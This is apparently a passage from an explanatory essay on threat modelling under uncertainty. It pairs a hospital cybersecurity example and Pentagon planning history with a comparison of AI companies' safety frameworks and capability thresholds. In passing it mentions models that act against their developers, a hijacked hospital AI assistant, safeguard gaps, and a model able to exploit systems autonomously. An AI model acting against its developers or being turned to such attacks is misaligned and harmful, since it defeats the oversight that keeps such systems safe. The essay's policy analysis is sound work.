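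The 80 per cent figure also needs checking, because it assumes that everyone uses the keys. If agency nurses account for a quarter of the harm from pathway A and never receive a key, the real figure is 60 per cent, and A would have to account for more than half of all harm to justify the purchase. The figure also falls to 60 per cent if blocked criminals switch to another pathway and cause a quarter of the prevented harm there.

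Gaps like this occur in practice. Anthropic deployed its first models with blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. Anyone who assumed during those eleven months that the safeguard was fully effective would have overestimated it.

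### Watch for a change of form

The planners then decide which signs would show that the harm is taking a different form, and what they will do about each. If fewer than half of attempted break-ins in each of two consecutive quarters start with a message to staff, the planners will recalculate A's share. If another hospital loses a day of emergency care to a hijacked AI assistant, they will check what their own assistant can reach. They will add a row to the table within a month for any incident that fits none of the pathways, even if it did no damage.

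Writing these down early helps, because people who have just spent their budget on security keys will be reluctant to notice that criminals have stopped stealing passwords.

AI companies rely heavily on tests of what their models can do. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" below its danger levels, so a model should trigger a warning before it becomes capable of severe harm. If models improve faster than expected, the company can test more often or move the thresholds.

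A sign can also reach its limit and stop showing further change. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Planners should check that each sign can still register further change, and they should have a replacement ready.

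### Fix dates for revision

Britain kept the same pandemic strategy from 2011 until after Covid-19 arrived, partly because nothing forced anyone to revisit it. The trust's planners schedule a review every six months and hold an extra one if a sign appears.

At each review, the planners score the old list before they write a new one. Suppose the trust has lost 40 hours to attacks since the last review, 10 of them to incidents that fit no pathway. The unlisted share for that period is 25 per cent, which the planners can compare with the figure from Kahn and Wiener's list. One period proves little, but after several years the trust would know how good its planners are at predicting form.

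Google DeepMind reviews its safety framework at least once a year, while Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation group METR, lists 12 company policies that provide for updates but only nine that cover how often the company will test its models.

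Frequent revision makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has learned something about the danger or has found a promise inconvenient. Anthropic (2026), for example, lists five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Anthropic keeps the old versions online with a record of the changes, so readers can at least look for themselves. The trust should do the same with its old tables.

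### What the AI companies' frameworks name

The main AI companies organise their threat models around capability thresholds, which are descriptions of dangerous things a model could do. They plan extra protection for any model that reaches one. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives meaningful help to a "novice" trying to create a known threat.

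Google DeepMind says it sets its thresholds by identifying "the main foreseeable paths" by which a model could cause severe harm, then working out the minimum abilities a model would need to do so. This is a sensible way to turn paths into tests, but it sets no threshold for a path that nobody foresaw.

The three companies don't name the same pathways.

| Pathway | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
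|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No | Under study | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation of people | No | Dropped | Yes, as "exploratory" |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Models that act against their developers | Yes | Under study | Yes, at a lower level |

The lists have changed over time. In March 2025, Anthropic's policy still had a threshold covering nuclear and radiological weapons as well as chemical and biological ones (Anthropic, 2026). The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, in 2024, treated autonomy as a separate area and did not include manipulation, according to AGORA's summary, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*.

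OpenAI moved the other way on manipulation, removing persuasion from its list in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the new framework's clearer categories, while others, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, voiced concerns. The influence campaigns observed since then don't settle who was right about persuasion. But a company that stops measuring a danger also stops collecting the evidence that would show whether dropping it was a mistake.

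OpenAI's main list includes only dangers that meet five criteria. The danger must have an identifiable causal pathway, the relevant ability must be measurable, and there must be a plausible threat of severe harm. The harm must also be one that nobody could have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. These criteria keep the list short and testable, but they exclude slow harms and any danger whose causal pathway nobody can yet describe. OpenAI keeps a second list of dangers to study, which covers part of this gap.

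Hacking has tested two of these frameworks. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, though its policy did not require this. The version of the policy it published in July still had no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic's managers deserve credit for noticing the danger and acting on it, but outsiders can't hold a company to a precaution it never promised to take.

OpenAI did have a threshold, and its Astra model reached it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that the model had met the "Critical" level, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. But the 2025 framework had not specified what protection a model at that level would need, and required OpenAI to halt further development until somebody had worked that out. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness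 Framework* had pointed out this omission soon after the framework came out. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework, and that its new monitoring added about 20 per cent to its computing costs. OpenAI had foreseen the form of this danger fairly well but had left much of the response until the danger was close.

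### How the Pentagon stopped naming its enemy

American military planners faced a similar uncertainty after the Soviet Union collapsed. Through the 1990s they sized their forces for two regional wars, one in north-east Asia and one in south-west Asia. The Department of Defense's *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* of 2001 replaced this "threat-based" planning with a "capabilities-based" approach, on the grounds that nobody could know which country or group would threaten the United States decades later, but planners could anticipate what an enemy might be able to do. They would focus more on how an adversary might fight than on who it was or where the war would be. The Department wanted a portfolio of abilities that would be useful in many wars, instead of forces suited to two particular ones.

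The Strategic Studies Institute, part of the US Army War College, dates the first moves towards the idea to the early 1990s. It became famous because the department sent the review to Congress on 30 September 2001, less than three weeks after the attacks on New York and Washington. Nextgov's *DOD strategy embraces uncertainty* (2001) noted that officials had largely written the review before the attacks but presented the attacks as support for its approach. This support is weak because a plan that tells people to expect surprises will seem to fit any surprise. The review would deserve more credit only if it had prompted some useful preparation.

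An essay in USNI News (2015) called capabilities-based planning "intellectually lazy and simple to execute", because officials no longer had to study a real opponent and the particular problems of fighting it. The criticism is partly fair, since an enemy's aims affect what it will attack and a list of abilities doesn't include them.

AI companies base their thresholds on capabilities too, because they can test what a model can do long before they know who will misuse it. But their thresholds still take some account of the actor. Anthropic distinguishes between people with a basic technical education who want help with an existing type of weapon and well-funded teams trying to develop a new one. This distinction is useful because a filter on the chatbot may stop an amateur, but a well-funded team might steal the model and run it without the filter.

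### Choosing without agreed probabilities

The trust's calculation needs a figure for A's share, and the planners may never agree on one. Robust decision making is a method for such cases. *Shaping the next one hundred years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), from RAND, presents it as a way to choose long-term policies. The book advises planners to consider many plausible futures, look for a strategy that does reasonably well in most of them instead of the best one for a single forecast, and let the strategy change as new information arrives.

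Lempert and Popper describe a process in which planners propose a strategy they think is robust, and a computer searches for futures in which it fails. The planners then change the strategy and try again. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) gives an example from climate policy, where a "safety valve" would keep emissions falling without letting the cost rise too high.

A small version for the trust compares three strategies in three futures. The third strategy splits the money equally between the two safeguards, on the assumption that half the money buys half the effect.

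| Pathway A's share | Keys only | Recovery plan only | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 30% | 22% |
| 40% | 32% | 30% | 29% |
| 60% | 48% | 30% | 35% |
| **Largest shortfall from the best choice** | 14 points | 18 points | 13 points |

Splitting the money isn't the best choice in any of these futures, but its largest shortfall is slightly smaller than that of either safeguard alone. A planner who can't estimate A's share and wants to avoid a large mistake might reasonably prefer splitting the money. A real study would vary many more assumptions, including the one about half the money, which is doubtful for security keys because a criminal may need only one employee without a key.

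Planners using this method still have to judge which futures are plausible enough to include, and they can't test a strategy against a future nobody thought of. If they had considered only futures in which A carries 40 per cent or more, the keys would have looked best every time. Robust decision making is most useful for showing which assumption a plan depends on. Here the trust would learn to watch whether A's share is above or below 37.5 per cent, and could stop arguing about the rest.

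### Why the pathways should still be detailed

Detailed scenarios are useful even when the form of a threat is uncertain, because they can reveal gaps that a general discussion of "resilience" would miss. Suppose the trust's managers work through an attack that locks the records at 4 a.m. on a Saturday. They find that the duty manager would need to call the contractor who looks after the backups, but the contractor's number is in a file on the locked system.

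People can also test the details. If the plan assumes that staff can restore the records in 12 hours, the trust can run a trial. If the trial takes 40 hours, the planners will have to lower their estimate of what the recovery plan achieves.

Detail also helps outsiders find gaps in a threat model. In February 2026 Anthropic published a case that the risk from automated AI research was low. METR reviewed it and objected that it overlooked how AI could create the same danger by substantially speeding up research before automating all of it. METR could find this gap because Anthropic had written down the routes it was considering.

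Detail also makes people act. Shell's managers did little with scenarios that had no clear link to their decisions, and a hospital board is more likely to pay for offline records after spending a morning pretending to have no records. But the board may then overestimate how likely the scenario is, as people did with the Californian earthquake and flood. The planners can guard against this by fixing the shares before the exercise and changing them afterwards only if somebody has learned a new fact.

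### Too specific and too general

A threat model can be so specific that it misses the event. The trust could spend three years defending against pathway A, with security keys for every member of staff, filters for suspicious messages and a course on spotting fraud. If attackers then disabled the blood-testing company, every safeguard would work as designed, but ambulances would still have to go elsewhere. Britain's influenza plan failed in a similar way.

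A threat model can also be too general to guide decisions. "The trust will maintain resilience against AI-enabled threats" covers every pathway, including the unlisted ones, and no incident could prove it wrong. But it would justify buying the keys, the recovery plan or better car park cameras equally well.

AI companies face the same trade-off. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy defined capability levels and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next one. The current policy mostly asks developers for a strong argument that their systems are safe. Anthropic says this is because it can't yet specify which tests or protections will be appropriate, and it admits that developers may have very different ideas of what a good argument is. The new approach can better accommodate dangers that nobody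 foresaw, but it makes a broken promise harder to recognise. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, makes the related complaint that Google DeepMind still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

Planners can check whether a threat model is too general or too specific before they spend any money. To test whether it is too general, they can ask two colleagues who didn't help write it to each use it to choose between the keys and the recovery plan. If the colleagues choose differently and both can quote the document in support, it needs more detail. To test whether it is too specific, planners can count how many of the last ten attacks on hospitals in other regions fit a listed pathway. If four don't, a 15 per cent share for unlisted pathways is probably too low.
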